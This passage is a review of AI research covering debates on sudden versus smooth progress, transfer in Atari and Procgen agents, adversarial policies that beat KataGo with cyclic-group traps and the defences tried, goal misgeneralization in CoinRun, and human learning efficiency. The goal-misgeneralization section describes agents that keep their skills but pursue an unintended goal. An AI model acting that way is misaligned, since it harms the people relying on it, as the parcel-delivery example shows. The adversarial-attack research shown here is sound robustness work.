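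Hanson replied that his question had always been whether one small system could outgrow the rest of the world across a range of tasks as wide as the economy. Computer science, he said, already had many simple, general tools that beat people at particular jobs, such as methods for sorting lists or fitting a line to data, and AlphaGo Zero was one more. In his experience, most real problems need complicated combinations of such tools, and the main difficulty is managing that complexity. He had estimated that at past rates of progress, averaged over all fields, human-level AI might take centuries.

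Yudkowsky's argument about discarded knowledge is sound for Go, but it depends on the features of the game that make self-play possible. Everything people knew about good play could be rediscovered from the rules. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay objected that no one can work out facts about China from the rules of anything. People learn such facts from other people, and the commenter predicted that a general AI would have to get most of its knowledge the same way. Yudkowsky had anticipated part of this objection, arguing that Go had taken people centuries too, even though they had the complete rules, so missing information could not be the only thing that slowed them down.

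The argument that a single project could pull ahead held up less well. Yudkowsky thought that if nobody else could build AlphaGo Zero, the reason would be Google's special chips, DeepMind's expertise, or both. But by 2019 KataGo had used modest hardware to surpass Facebook's reproduction of AlphaZero, so DeepMind's large lead lasted only about two years.

Hanson's reply has the opposite weakness, because it is hard for any single result to count against it. Commenters told him that AlphaGo Zero did more than add a tool, since it replaced several complicated parts with one simple part and performed better. Hanson did not think its advantage was larger or broader than that of earlier tools. But a commenter who leaned towards his view had said that two things would change their mind: a scientific consensus that the human brain is simple and uniform, or a long run of AI systems that became more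 capable without becoming more complicated. Hanson called this a reasonable statement of the most relevant evidence.

The participants also discussed a nearer test, whether the method would work in chess. One commenter doubted it because simply counting the pieces works so well in chess, and suggested that the best size for a neural network in a chess program might be zero. Another expected the method to work with almost no changes. Within two months AlphaZero had beaten Stockfish. The sceptic then calculated that AlphaZero had about 5,000 times as much processing power. That is roughly 12 doublings, which at 20 Elo points each might have made Stockfish about 240 points stronger, more than enough to close the gap. The calculation treats very different chips as interchangeable, but the objection was fair at the time. It no longer held once Stockfish itself adopted a small neural network to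 evaluate positions.

Language models provided a broader test. In 2020 Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster, reread Yudkowsky's essay and remarked that much of it also applied to GPT-2 and GPT-3, OpenAI's language models of 2019 and 2020. Both models used a simple, standard design and a great deal of computation. GPT-3 could do many language tasks from a few examples, in some cases better than specialised systems, and most of its improvement over GPT-2 came from its size. This is close to the evidence Hanson had accepted as relevant, and it counts in favour of Yudkowsky's view of simple designs.

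Other parts of the result fit Hanson's view better. AlphaGo Zero could do without accumulated human knowledge, but language models depended mainly on it, learning from an enormous store of human writing. The leading systems of 2026 still begin with that writing, even though reinforcement learning is now a large part of their training. The lead of any one project was also short. A year after his first comment, Kokotajlo judged that GPT-3 had been a year or two ahead of everyone else and that others had since clearly surpassed it.

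### Learning Go from as many games as a person plays

Yudkowsky compared three days of training with centuries of human play, but the comparison looks different when measured in games. In 2016, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues asked machine learning researchers when AI would beat the best Go players after training on only as many games as those players had played, suggesting about 50,000 games as Lee Sedol's lifetime total. The median answer, published in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), was about 18 years, or roughly 2034. Most of these researchers therefore thought that an important part of the problem was still unsolved after AlphaGo had won.

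AlphaGo Zero's first run took 4.9 million games, about 98 times Lee's total. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay instead compared it with the number of games played by all of humanity. Someone who plays two games a day for 60 years plays about 44,000. If 120 million people have ever played at that rate, humanity has needed about 5 trillion games to reach its present level, a million times as many as AlphaGo Zero. The commenter added that a program that became as strong in 44,000 games would be a reason for real worry, which is nearly the same test as the survey's.

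Both comparisons are somewhat unfair. Lee learned what earlier players had found out from teachers and books. But most of the 5 trillion games were between amateurs and added nothing to that knowledge. Experienced players also objected to counting games at all, because professionals improve largely by solving Go problems, going over finished games and reading out variations. A single slow game can teach them as much as ten fast ones. AlphaGo Zero likewise got more out of each game by running a search before every move. A count of games measures how much feedback a learner gets from real results, but not how much it thinks about each one.

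### Smooth or sudden progress

By 2021 the main argument was between Yudkowsky and Christiano, who agreed that AI might eventually transform the world and that this could go very badly. They disagreed about what would happen before then. Christiano had predicted that world output would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 per cent a year, compared with roughly 3 per cent today, so people would see enormous changes before the most extreme ones. The two discussed this prediction in September 2021. Yudkowsky expected growth to stay near its usual rate until an AI became powerful enough to bypass the ordinary economy.

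AlphaGo was one of his examples. He argued that little in it was new, counting everything it took from earlier AI, such as the basic mathematics of neural networks. Yet it broke the trend in Go. Earlier systems had most of AlphaGo's technology without having most of its strength. In general, he thought, having 95 per cent of the parts may not produce even 10 per cent of the effect.

A nuclear reactor shows how this can happen. If each generation of neutrons is 0.999 times as large as the one before, fewer than one in 20,000 remain after 10,000 generations. If the factor is 1.001, there are about 22,000 times as many as at the start. The reaction therefore dies out in one reactor and explodes in another that is almost identical. Yudkowsky thought AI that improves AI would behave the same way. AlphaGo never worked on its own design, so it supports only his more modest claim that small changes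 in technology can bring large changes in performance.

Christiano attributed the jump in Go to a lack of earlier investment, telling Yudkowsky that few people had worked on it. When many people work on a problem and a lot of money is at stake, he argued, they find the easy improvements early and progress becomes steadier. His examples were machine translation, image recognition and self-driving cars, where he saw a long slog. Because AI that could transform the economy would be worth so much, he expected huge investment well before it arrived, and therefore no jump like the one in Go.

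Yudkowsky replied that even the most competitive markets make sudden moves, and that a trend is easy to find afterwards. He did not remember AI researchers announcing, a year before AlphaGo, that they would soon beat professional players. This second reply is only partly right. Nobody made such an announcement in public, but good forecasts existed and few people paid attention to them. Yamashita had drawn the trend line in 2011, Bowling had given his five-year estimate, and experts on game AI had said what a large company could do.

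AI Impacts took a view closer to Christiano's. It doubted that finding one simple algorithm behind intelligence, perhaps the one used in programs like AlphaZero, would bring a sudden leap, because people have invented many simple things and large jumps are still rare. It had not checked whether AlphaZero was a real jump in the ability to play several games with one system, or whether anyone had tried hard to do this before. If both were true, it would expect more jumps on the way to AGI, but only slightly more, because this would be a single case among many areas of steady progress.

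### EfficientZero and the search for a bet

EfficientZero, a new variant of MuZero, learned Atari games from about two hours of play each, and its median score was 2.8 times the previous best for that amount of practice. In November 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed whether this was the kind of leap that Christiano's view made unlikely. Yudkowsky first thought that the result, if true, refuted that view.

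They agreed that the right measure was how much more practice the older method would need to reach the same score, rather than the ratio of scores. One outside estimate was four times as much as an improved version of MuZero, and Christiano suspected that the true figure was higher. He guessed that the previous two years had brought about fourfold and twofold gains, so another fourfold gain would be fast but broadly consistent with them. The improvement over earlier results was also large in only about 8 of the 27 games.

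Christiano's main point was again that little effort had gone into the problem. Few people were working on learning Atari games in two hours, and the best earlier result came from a small academic group. EfficientZero combined that group's way of predicting what would happen next with MuZero's search, and he thought most specialists would have expected the combination to work. He thought the chance of such a gain had probably been above 10 per cent. He would have been more surprised if DeepMind had tried hard to do the same thing and failed.

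Yudkowsky then asked whether Christiano's view depended on AGI coming from the mainstream of the field instead of a neglected area like this one. Christiano agreed that it did. He expected anything close to transformative AI to come from an area with far more investment than language models had in 2021. He said a big practical success from a clever idea in an uncrowded field would seriously challenge his view, and the Atari result would have counted if it had turned out to be the missing ingredient for useful robots. Yudkowsky did not accept the assumption. If DeepMind could leave a gap like this in its own line of research, he saw no reason why the last step to AGI could not come from a similar gap.

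This exchange clarified the disagreement more than the one about Go did. Both views allow for jumps in neglected areas, so neither AlphaGo nor EfficientZero is strong evidence for one over the other. In a crowded and valuable area, a jump would support Yudkowsky's view, and a long run of steady progress would support Christiano's.

Christiano and Yudkowsky had already tried to turn their views into bets when they spoke with Cotra. Christiano offered to bet on almost anything, from test scores to wages, and complained that Yudkowsky kept claiming a better record without making predictions that could turn out wrong. Yudkowsky answered that in the short run he would follow the same trends as everyone else. He expected some trends to start rising faster than before but could not say which, just as he could not have picked Go in 2015. His one general prediction was that AI would take less and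 less time to go from barely managing a task to beating every human at it, as it had taken less time in Go than in chess. Christiano expected this to take years in most fields, so they did not clearly disagree about that either.

Christiano and Yudkowsky eventually found a question on which their forecasts differed. Late in 2021, Christiano gave AI an 8 per cent chance of reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky gave it at least 16 per cent. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, which was enough for gold. Both men had thought this unlikely, but Yudkowsky had given it at least twice the probability that Christiano had, so the result is modest evidence in Yudkowsky's favour (at least one bit).

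The success in mathematics is also stronger evidence that progress is fast than that it is sudden. By 2025 mathematics was a prominent goal of the field's richest laboratories, so the success came from the mainstream, as Christiano had said important advances would, but earlier than he expected. The same laboratories produced the leading systems of 2026. World output is growing far more slowly than the 19 per cent a year that would double it in four years, and no AI has bypassed the economy in the way Yudkowsky described, so their main disagreement is still unresolved.

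## What trained agents do when the game is changed

Brundage argued that general systems would need to transfer what they learn from one task to another. Researchers can test the simplest kind of transfer, which involves no further learning, by changing the game after an agent has finished training.

### Memorised moves and altered Atari games

Because Atari games are deterministic, a first worry was that agents might ignore the screen and repeat a memorised sequence of moves. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) demonstrated this strategy with a program called the Brute, which replays the best sequence it has found so far and occasionally tries a random change. After 50 million frames of Space Invaders, it averaged 1,432 points, more than twice DQN's 673.

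Machado and colleagues then added *sticky actions*, which give the emulator a 25 per cent chance at every frame of repeating the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. The chance that 20 changes of action in a row take effect on time is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3 per cent, so a memorised sequence soon goes wrong. The Brute lost at least 60 per cent of its score in each of the five games tested, and its score in Space Invaders fell to 148. DQN's scores changed by at most 11 per cent, so it had learned to react to what happened in the game rather than simply memorising a sequence. But the experiment does not measure transfer, because each agent was tested under the same conditions in which it trained.

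In *Schema Networks*, Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017) used Breakout to test transfer. They trained A3C, a successor to DQN, on the standard game and then ran it on versions with a different layout. They compared it with their own program, the Schema Network, which learns rules of cause and effect (for example, that a brick disappears and brings a reward when the ball hits it) and plans backwards from a reward to the actions that would produce it. The table gives average scores without practice in the new version.

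| Change to Breakout | A3C, screen only | A3C, with objects labelled | Schema Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paddle a few pixels higher | 0.6 | 11.1 | 41.4 |
| Wall in the middle of the screen | 9.6 | 8.0 | 35.2 |
| One group of bricks that moves when hit | 6.8 | 6.9 | 21.4 |
| Three balls and no bricks | −39.4 | −17.5 | −0.1 |

The Schema Network scored 36.3 in standard Breakout, so raising the paddle did not hurt its performance. The experiment does not prove that a shift of a few pixels ruins a deep reinforcement learning agent, though people often cite it as proof. Kansky and colleagues do not give A3C's score in the standard game, so we cannot tell how much of its poor result was due to the change. A3C also had only 200,000 frames of training, a thousandth of what DQN had in 2015, and its scores varied greatly from game to game. The experiment does suggest that a program which represents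 objects and their effects separately can reuse that knowledge when the layout changes. However, the Schema Network had an advantage because it received a list of objects and did not have to find them in the pixels.

In *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018) ran a better-controlled test on DQN itself. Many Atari games have several modes, which their designers added decades ago to entertain people. Farebrother and colleagues trained DQN for 50 million frames on the default mode of each of four games, then tested it on other modes. For comparison, they trained new networks on each of those other modes for the same number of frames.

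| Change | Score in the default mode | Score after the change | New network trained on the changed mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: some cars change speed | 31.4 | 15.8 | 29.9 |
| Freeway: more traffic, faster, with buses | 31.4 | 0.2 | 4.8 |
| Hero: play starts at level 5 | 9,034 | 82 | 1,425 |
| Breakout: bricks are invisible until hit | 72.5 | 43.4 | 67.6 |
| Space Invaders: the shields move | 699 | 259 | 754 |
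| Space Invaders: aliens are invisible until hit | 699 | 179 | 518 |

In Freeway the player guides a chicken across a busy road, and the strategy "go up and avoid the cars" works in every mode. DQN evidently learned something narrower. As it trained on the default mode, its score in the modes with heavier traffic first rose, then fell. The later training was *overfitting* the network to details of the default mode, which made it worse at the heavier-traffic modes. Other parts of machine learning have standard remedies for this problem.

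Farebrother and colleagues combined a penalty on large weights, as in AlphaGo Zero, with *dropout*, which switches off random units during training so that the network cannot rely on any small group of them. The score with heavier traffic in Freeway rose from 0.2 to 5.8, and the score with moving shields rose from 259 to 456, but the score with invisible bricks fell from 43 to 31. In seven of the nine modes tested, a new network trained from scratch still did better.

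The remedies helped more when the network could keep learning. After 50 million frames of training on the harder version of Hero, a network that started from the regularised weights scored 4,105, while one that started from random weights scored 1,425. So the regularised network had already learned things that were useful in the new mode, even though its frozen policy could hardly score there.

### How many levels an agent needs

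Atari games average fewer than ten modes each, too few to show how the variety of an agent's training affects its ability to transfer. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) solved this with CoinRun, a game whose levels a program generates from a number. A character starts on the far left of each level and has to avoid monsters and pits to reach a coin on the far right.

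Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and one on an unlimited supply, then tested them on levels they had not seen. Every agent played for 256 million steps, so their training differed only in the variety of levels. The small network in the table has DQN's three-layer design, and the larger one is deeper. The figures are percentages of levels completed.

| Training levels | Small network, training | Small network, test | Larger network, training | Larger network, test |
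|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

After training on 100 levels, both networks completed almost every training level but only two-thirds of the new ones. With 16,000 training levels, the small network's gap between training and test scores shrank from 33 points to less than 2, but about a third of that reduction came from a lower training score, because the network could no longer master every level it practised. The larger network's gap shrank to 2 points with 4,000 levels, and its training score barely fell. It needed enough variety in its training levels to outperform the small network on the test, and with 100 levels it did no better.

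The number of training levels an agent needs in order to handle new ones depends on the game. In a maze game where the agent saw only its immediate surroundings, an agent trained on 16,000 mazes completed 99 per cent of those and 87 per cent of new ones. The gap disappeared with 128,000 training mazes.

In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) extended the test to the 16 games of Procgen. Agents overfitted badly to small sets of levels in almost every game, and some needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap between their scores on training levels and on new ones. In many games a larger training set also raised the score on the training levels, probably because the agent learned skills on easy levels that it needed for the hard ones.

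In another experiment, agents played the levels in a fixed order, as in most Atari games, and had to complete each one to reach the next. They became good at the first several levels and seemed to be making progress. When Cobbe and colleagues put the levels in random order, the agents turned out to have learned almost nothing about the games in general. An agent that reacts to the screen, as DQN does, can still learn only how to react in the few places it visits.

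These results are good evidence that deep reinforcement learning can produce skills that transfer to new levels. But the transfer is limited because the same generator makes the training and test levels, so a new CoinRun level is a new arrangement of familiar platforms, monsters and pits.

### Beating KataGo by playing badly

A Go program trained by self-play sees an enormous variety of positions, but only those that its own style of play leads to. An opponent with a different style can lead it into unfamiliar positions without any change to the rules. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained neural networks to do this to KataGo.

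The attacking network, called the *adversary*, trained by playing against frozen copies of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. In its tree search, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It first faced early, weak versions of KataGo and then the strongest version, which played without search at first and then with increasing amounts of it.

The first adversary won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, when the computer scoring rules still favoured the adversary. A simple restriction on passing stopped this attack completely. Wang and colleagues then trained a second adversary against the restricted program, and this adversary exploited a deeper weakness.

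The second adversary places a small group of stones that looks dead, and KataGo surrounds it with a ring of connected stones, which the researchers call a *cyclic group*. The adversary then slowly surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. For most of the game KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent, often until one move before the capture. In one game it could have saved the ring, and won easily, at any time before move 189. The team's Go expert thought that a person who had played for a few months might have found the necessary move.

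This adversary won all 1,000 games when KataGo played without search. It won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than any human. KataGo still lost 72 per cent of 50 games when it ran 10 million simulations per move, which takes more than an hour per move on a good home computer.

The adversary beats KataGo despite playing Go at a beginner's level. It ranked at about 17 kyu in more than 2,300 games against the public on the KGS server. Ordinary amateurs beat it, even though KataGo beats every human.

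People can use the strategy too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90 per cent of his own against a top-ranked KataGo program on KGS, without a computer's help. He also won after giving it a nine-stone head start, with which a professional would almost never lose to anyone. According to *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023), the team's summary, the strategy is simple enough to teach another person. Others have since used it against Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and FineArt.

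To check that the ring itself was the problem, Wang and colleagues built pairs of positions that differed by only a stone or two. The difference broke the ring but left the best move and the likely winner unchanged. Many versions of KataGo still evaluated the two positions very differently.

More search helped KataGo up to a point. In eight of ten positions where it had made its losing mistake with 1,600 simulations, it found a winning move when allowed 500,000. But when the adversary played more strongly, the researchers found five positions in which KataGo still chose a losing move after a billion simulations. The adversary had learned to set its traps further ahead. In games the adversary won, KataGo's decisive mistake came an average of about six moves before the capture when KataGo used little search, and about eight moves before when it used 10 million simulations.

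### Attempts to repair the weakness

In December 2022 David Wu, KataGo's developer, set 0.08 per cent of its self-play games to start from hand-picked positions with cyclic groups. By May 2023 the original adversary had lost all 50 games against a new version that ran only 32 simulations per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47 per cent of games against the same version running 4,096 simulations per move. It still used cyclic groups, built in a slightly different way.

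Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three kinds of defence. The first was Wu's method, which he had continued for another year with more positions. For the second, they trained KataGo and an adversary in turn for nine rounds, so that KataGo could learn to resist each new attack. For the third, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. Wu had suggested that convolution might cause the weakness, since it analyses the board by combining small local patterns. They then trained a new adversary against each defended program.

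| Defence | Adversary's wins at 65,536 simulations per move |
|---|---|
| Practice from hand-picked positions | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

All three programs still lost to cyclic attacks, so convolution cannot fully explain the weakness. With much less search, the transformer even lost 2.5 per cent of its games to the original adversary, which had never trained against it. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program then meets only opponents that misjudge the same positions as it does.

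The defences did make KataGo harder to beat. With 4,096 simulations, the undefended KataGo had lost 97 per cent of its games, while the program from the nine rounds lost only 4 per cent to another new adversary. With 512 simulations, the program still lost 81 per cent of its games to that adversary, which took less than 5 per cent as much computation to train as the program did.

Over the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as teaching KataGo to resist them, so a method that finds weaknesses with less computation might allow a much better defence. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one candidate, MADRID, which searches for situations in which an agent plays badly, without having to train an opponent. It is meant to work with any kind of agent.

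### Shallow understanding or too little practice?

In a comment on the forum post *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, Wu explained this weakness without assuming that KataGo is unusually shallow. He estimated that large rings whose survival is in doubt occur in fewer than 0.1 per cent of games. Judging them correctly probably takes a more complicated method than judging other groups, and using a network's limited capacity for that method would rarely improve its play. Small rings, such as the stones around a single empty point, are very common, and KataGo handles them well.

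This explains the original mistake well, but not what happened after the repairs. By then KataGo had trained on many rings, yet it still misjudged new ones that differed in size, location or the stones inside them. These differences hardly matter to a human defender, because a ring of any shape, like any other group, is in danger when it is running out of empty points next to it. KataGo seems to have learned to recognise particular kinds of ring rather than to apply this general rule, which is a sign of shallow understanding, though only of one part of the game.

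A reader of *Beyond the Board*, a post about the later experiments, thought the newer attacks looked more like a problem of limited lookahead, because they delay the collapse beyond what the network can predict. The longer traps that worked against deeper search fit this idea. This explanation would make the failure less specific, but it does not explain why breaking a ring with a single stone changes KataGo's evaluation so much.

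The comparison with people is also unfair in one way, because the adversary trained against a fixed copy of KataGo, while a human player can learn from each defeat. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a program that kept learning during the contest might defend itself better. Wu told Scientific American that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases".

### The right skills and the wrong goal

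An agent can play skilfully in a new environment and still fail, whereas KataGo lost because it misjudged a position. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun levels in which the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they put the coin in random places, the agent still ran and jumped past the obstacles to the end of the level, but often missed the coin.

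Unlike in Freeway and Hero, where the agent could no longer play well, the agent here kept its skills but used them to pursue a different goal. The reward was correct, since the agent had only ever received points for touching the coin. But in every training level, getting the coin and going to the right-hand end led to the same actions and the same reward, so nothing in training favoured one goal over the other. Whether the agent learned the wrong goal therefore depends on what its designers wanted. In one of the paper's maze experiments, for example, the agent went to gems instead of lines, which is a mistake only if it was supposed to collect lines.

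The distinction matters because a skilful agent with the wrong goal can do more harm than an incompetent one. A delivery robot that cannot find its way around a new building will probably just stop, but one that has learned to go to the last door in the corridor, because all its training parcels went there, will efficiently deliver other people's parcels to that door.

A common reply is that this needs more varied training, not a new kind of algorithm. Langosco and colleagues' own results support this, since the failure became less likely as they placed the coin at random in a larger share of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes an agent that learned to find coins anywhere in the level after training with coins placed only in the rightmost 20 per cent. Once the coin was sometimes away from the wall, going to the wall no longer reliably earned the reward.

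But the training levels have to vary in the right way. An experiment in *CoinRun* (2023), a paper about this problem, used 100,000 training levels, ten times as many as any Procgen game had needed to close the gap between training and test performance. The coin was at the right-hand end of every level, and the standard agent still learned the wrong goal. It learned to cope with any arrangement of obstacles, but the levels gave it no information about which goal to pursue. A standard Procgen test would not reveal the mistake, because the coin is at the right-hand end of the test levels too.

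The same paper reports that a different algorithm, ACE, pursued the coin correctly. ACE continued to learn in the changed levels, but without rewards. This is an easier test than strict transfer, but the method would be useful where an agent can observe a new place before anyone has defined a reward for it.

Varied training works best when designers know what might change. They can easily move the coin once they notice that it is always in the same place. Professional Go players studied with KataGo for years, but nobody noticed its problem with rings until a network trained to beat the program found it. Even then, nine rounds of new examples did not cover all the rings that an opponent could build.

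## How much experience learning takes: people, priors and exploration

Human-normalised scores compare how well an agent and a person play, but don't account for how much each practised. DQN trained for about 924 hours on each Atari game, while the professional tester practised for about two. Cognitive scientists took this gap as a sign that people learn games differently, and AI researchers have spent a decade trying to close it.

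### Learning a game in 15 minutes

Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016), in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, chose Frostbite, a game that DQN played badly. The player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes and must get inside before time runs out. After 924 hours, DQN reached less than 10 per cent of the tester's level. A successor that replayed its memories more selectively reached 83 per cent, but it was barely better than random play after two hours and had reached only 19 per cent after 116 hours.

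Two of the researchers watched two minutes of expert play on YouTube and then tried the game themselves. Both beat the tester's average of 4,335 points. One scored 7,810 after about 15 minutes of practice, and the other scored 6,710 after at most 20 minutes.

Researchers who study a game are not typical beginners, but Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues (2017), in *Human Learning in Atari*, found much the same in 127 people recruited online. Each person played one of four games that was new to them, knowing only which keys to use. People beat random play within the first minute, and in three of the games they reached the tester's level within 15 minutes. This comparison slightly favours the beginners because it sets each person's best score so far against the tester's average. But within a few minutes people had also passed the score of a Double DQN agent with 115 hours of play, and that gap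 is far too large for the scoring method to explain.

A person new to Frostbite can already see, while the program has to learn to interpret pixels. This also explains only part of the difference. After 116 hours the improved DQN had reached 19 per cent of the tester's level, so it could evidently use the screen, but it needed another 115 hours to reach 46 per cent.

A reviewer of the paper by Lake and colleagues argued that people and DQN are not solving the same task, because a person comes to each game after years of solving related problems, while DQN starts with nothing. Lake and colleagues agreed, but concluded that machines should take on the human version of the task, which is to learn a new game using everything learned before.

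### What people bring to a new game

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much that earlier knowledge helps. They built a simple game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and an angry pink enemy, fetches a key and takes it to a door. They then disguised the game in various ways without changing the shortest route to the door. A new group of 120 people played each version without being told the goal.

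| Version of the game | Minutes to finish | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual pattern of key presses | 3.6 | 6 |
| Plain blocks replace the pictures of objects | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Pictures mislead (ice cream for spikes, fire for ladders) | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| As with disguised empty space, but no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
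| Plain blocks are hidden among decoy blocks of different colours | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All these visual clues are missing | 20 | 40 |

Knowing what a key is for helped people, but they relied more on the general assumptions that anything that stands out is worth investigating and that things that look alike behave alike. Infants have a basic notion of objects at about two months, long before they can recognise particular objects quickly.

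The 20-minute figure probably understates the effect, because many people gave up and the time limit was 30 minutes. Players also still knew that things fall down and that the left arrow moves them left. When the researchers also reversed gravity and scrambled the keys, they could hardly finish the game themselves, even though they had played an earlier version hundreds of times.

Dubey and colleagues also tested a reinforcement learning agent with a curiosity bonus on a smaller game. The agent needed about 4 million actions whether or not the objects were disguised. People needed 3,000 actions in the normal version and 6,500 in the disguised one, so the agent took about 1,300 times as many actions as people in the first and about 600 times as many in the second. The agent took almost twice as many actions when the platforms no longer looked alike. Dubey and colleagues attribute this to its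 convolutional network, which has a built-in assumption that similar things behave alike.

In Frostbite, by contrast, hiding what objects were made no clear difference. When Tsividis and colleagues blurred the birds and fish, beginners averaged 417 points in their first game, against 356 with the normal picture. The two results are compatible, because players know that real keys open doors, but they can't tell from real birds that a bird in Frostbite will push them around. The blurred shapes also still stood out as objects. Reading the game's manual raised the average first-game score to 1,848, and watching someone else play raised it to 1,144, so people could use both a description of the rules and an example to copy.

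Prior knowledge can also mislead. In another game by Dubey and colleagues, people walked straight to a princess, which ended the game, and missed rewards hidden in empty space. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

If people learn fast because of what they already assume, a program with the same assumptions should learn fast too. Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, using 90 simple video games and 300 human players. Their program, EMPA, assumes that a game consists of kinds of objects that move in certain ways and do something on contact, such as push, destroy or pick up. It looks for the rules that best explain what has happened so far and plans by simulating them. If two kinds of object have never touched, it plans to bring them together to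 see what happens.

The researchers measured efficiency as the share of levels completed multiplied by the number of levels completed per step. EMPA's efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's in 79 of the 90 games. Double DQN was more than 100 times less efficient than people in 67 games, and more than 10,000 times less efficient in 22 of those.

EMPA had a lot of help, however, because it received a list of objects and their positions instead of pixels, and it expressed its rules in part of the language the designers used to write the games. The experiment shows that general knowledge about objects and contact can be enough to learn at human speed, but not how a machine could acquire that knowledge itself.

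### Chollet's definition of intelligence

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argues that developers can "buy" skill at any known task by building in knowledge or supplying practice. His example is a program that stores a huge number of game situations with a good action for each, and in a new situation uses the action stored for the most similar one. With unlimited data, the program could master any video game, although it hardly generalises.

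We can infer that a human chess champion is intelligent, because nobody is born knowing chess and the champion must have used a general ability to learn it. Chollet argues that this inference fails for a machine that became skilled some other way. He cites OpenAI Five, which beat top players of the team video game Dota 2 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its public release, players well below champion level found strategies that reliably beat it.

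Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over a range of tasks. His measure accounts for what the system knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how much the tasks differ from anything it had already met. DQN's 924 hours of experience count against it, as does EMPA's prior knowledge of the language of its games. A fair comparison with people must also allow for their prior knowledge, so Chollet designed ARC, a set of puzzles that rely only on knowledge close to what he considers innate.

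*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) agrees that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all there is to intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a test built on one class of puzzle may measure aptitude for those puzzles. That objection applies more to the test than to the definition. A harder problem for the definition is that nobody knows how to measure what evolution and childhood supply. Chollet's narrower claim does not depend on that measurement. He argues that a high score at a known game is weak evidence of how well the player would handle a new one unless we also know what practice and built-in knowledge produced the score.

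### Finding the first reward

Montezuma's Revenge is the clearest example of a game where practice alone did not help. To earn the first points, the player has to climb down, cross the room, jump over a skull and climb up to a key. Lintunen and Machado (2026) estimate in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* that this takes about 70 decisions. With 18 actions available at each decision, a random player would produce one particular sequence of 70 about once in 10⁸⁸ attempts. Many sequences reach the key, so the true odds are far better, but DQN did not find one in 200 million frames. It therefore had no reward from which to learn its value estimates.

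In *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay*, Hosu and Rebedea (2016) describe another difficulty. A Breakout player who does nothing soon loses the ball, so the agent learns something even from failing, but in Montezuma's Revenge there is no penalty for standing still. People also don't explore at random. They keep going in one direction and know without trying that only "up" and "down" are useful on a ladder. Hosu and Rebedea addressed the problem by starting training games from 100 positions saved from a person's play, some of them close to a reward.

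Other researchers gave agents a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. With this method, the agent in *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) reached a peak of 6,600 points, more than the tester's average. In *First return, then explore* (2020), Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues identified two remaining faults in such methods. An agent can lose track of a promising area after exploring elsewhere, and its random exploratory actions can stop it from getting back there.

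The program Go-Explore keeps an archive of the situations it has reached and the best route to each. It shrinks the screen to a coarse grey picture, so that similar situations share one entry. It then repeatedly picks an entry, preferring those it has explored from less often, and returns there without exploring on the way. To return, it restores a saved state of the emulator, much as a person reloads a saved game. From there it acts at random for 100 steps and adds any new situations or better routes to the archive.

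This produces a fixed list of actions, which would soon stop working under sticky actions. A second phase therefore trains a network to follow the best routes under sticky actions, starting near the end of each route and moving the starting point back as the network succeeds. The finished network averaged 43,791 points in Montezuma's Revenge, compared with 11,618 for the best earlier agent under the same conditions and 4,753 for people. In Pitfall!, where no earlier agent had scored under those conditions, it averaged 6,954, slightly above the human score of 6,463.

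For most games the two phases took 12 billion frames, or more than six years of play. When the researchers defined situations by room, position and keys held, the average score in Montezuma's Revenge rose to 1.7 million, above the human record of 1.2 million, but this relied on people choosing which features mattered. Restoring saved states also requires a simulator. A version that instead learned to walk back to earlier situations still scored 97,728, also using the hand-chosen description.

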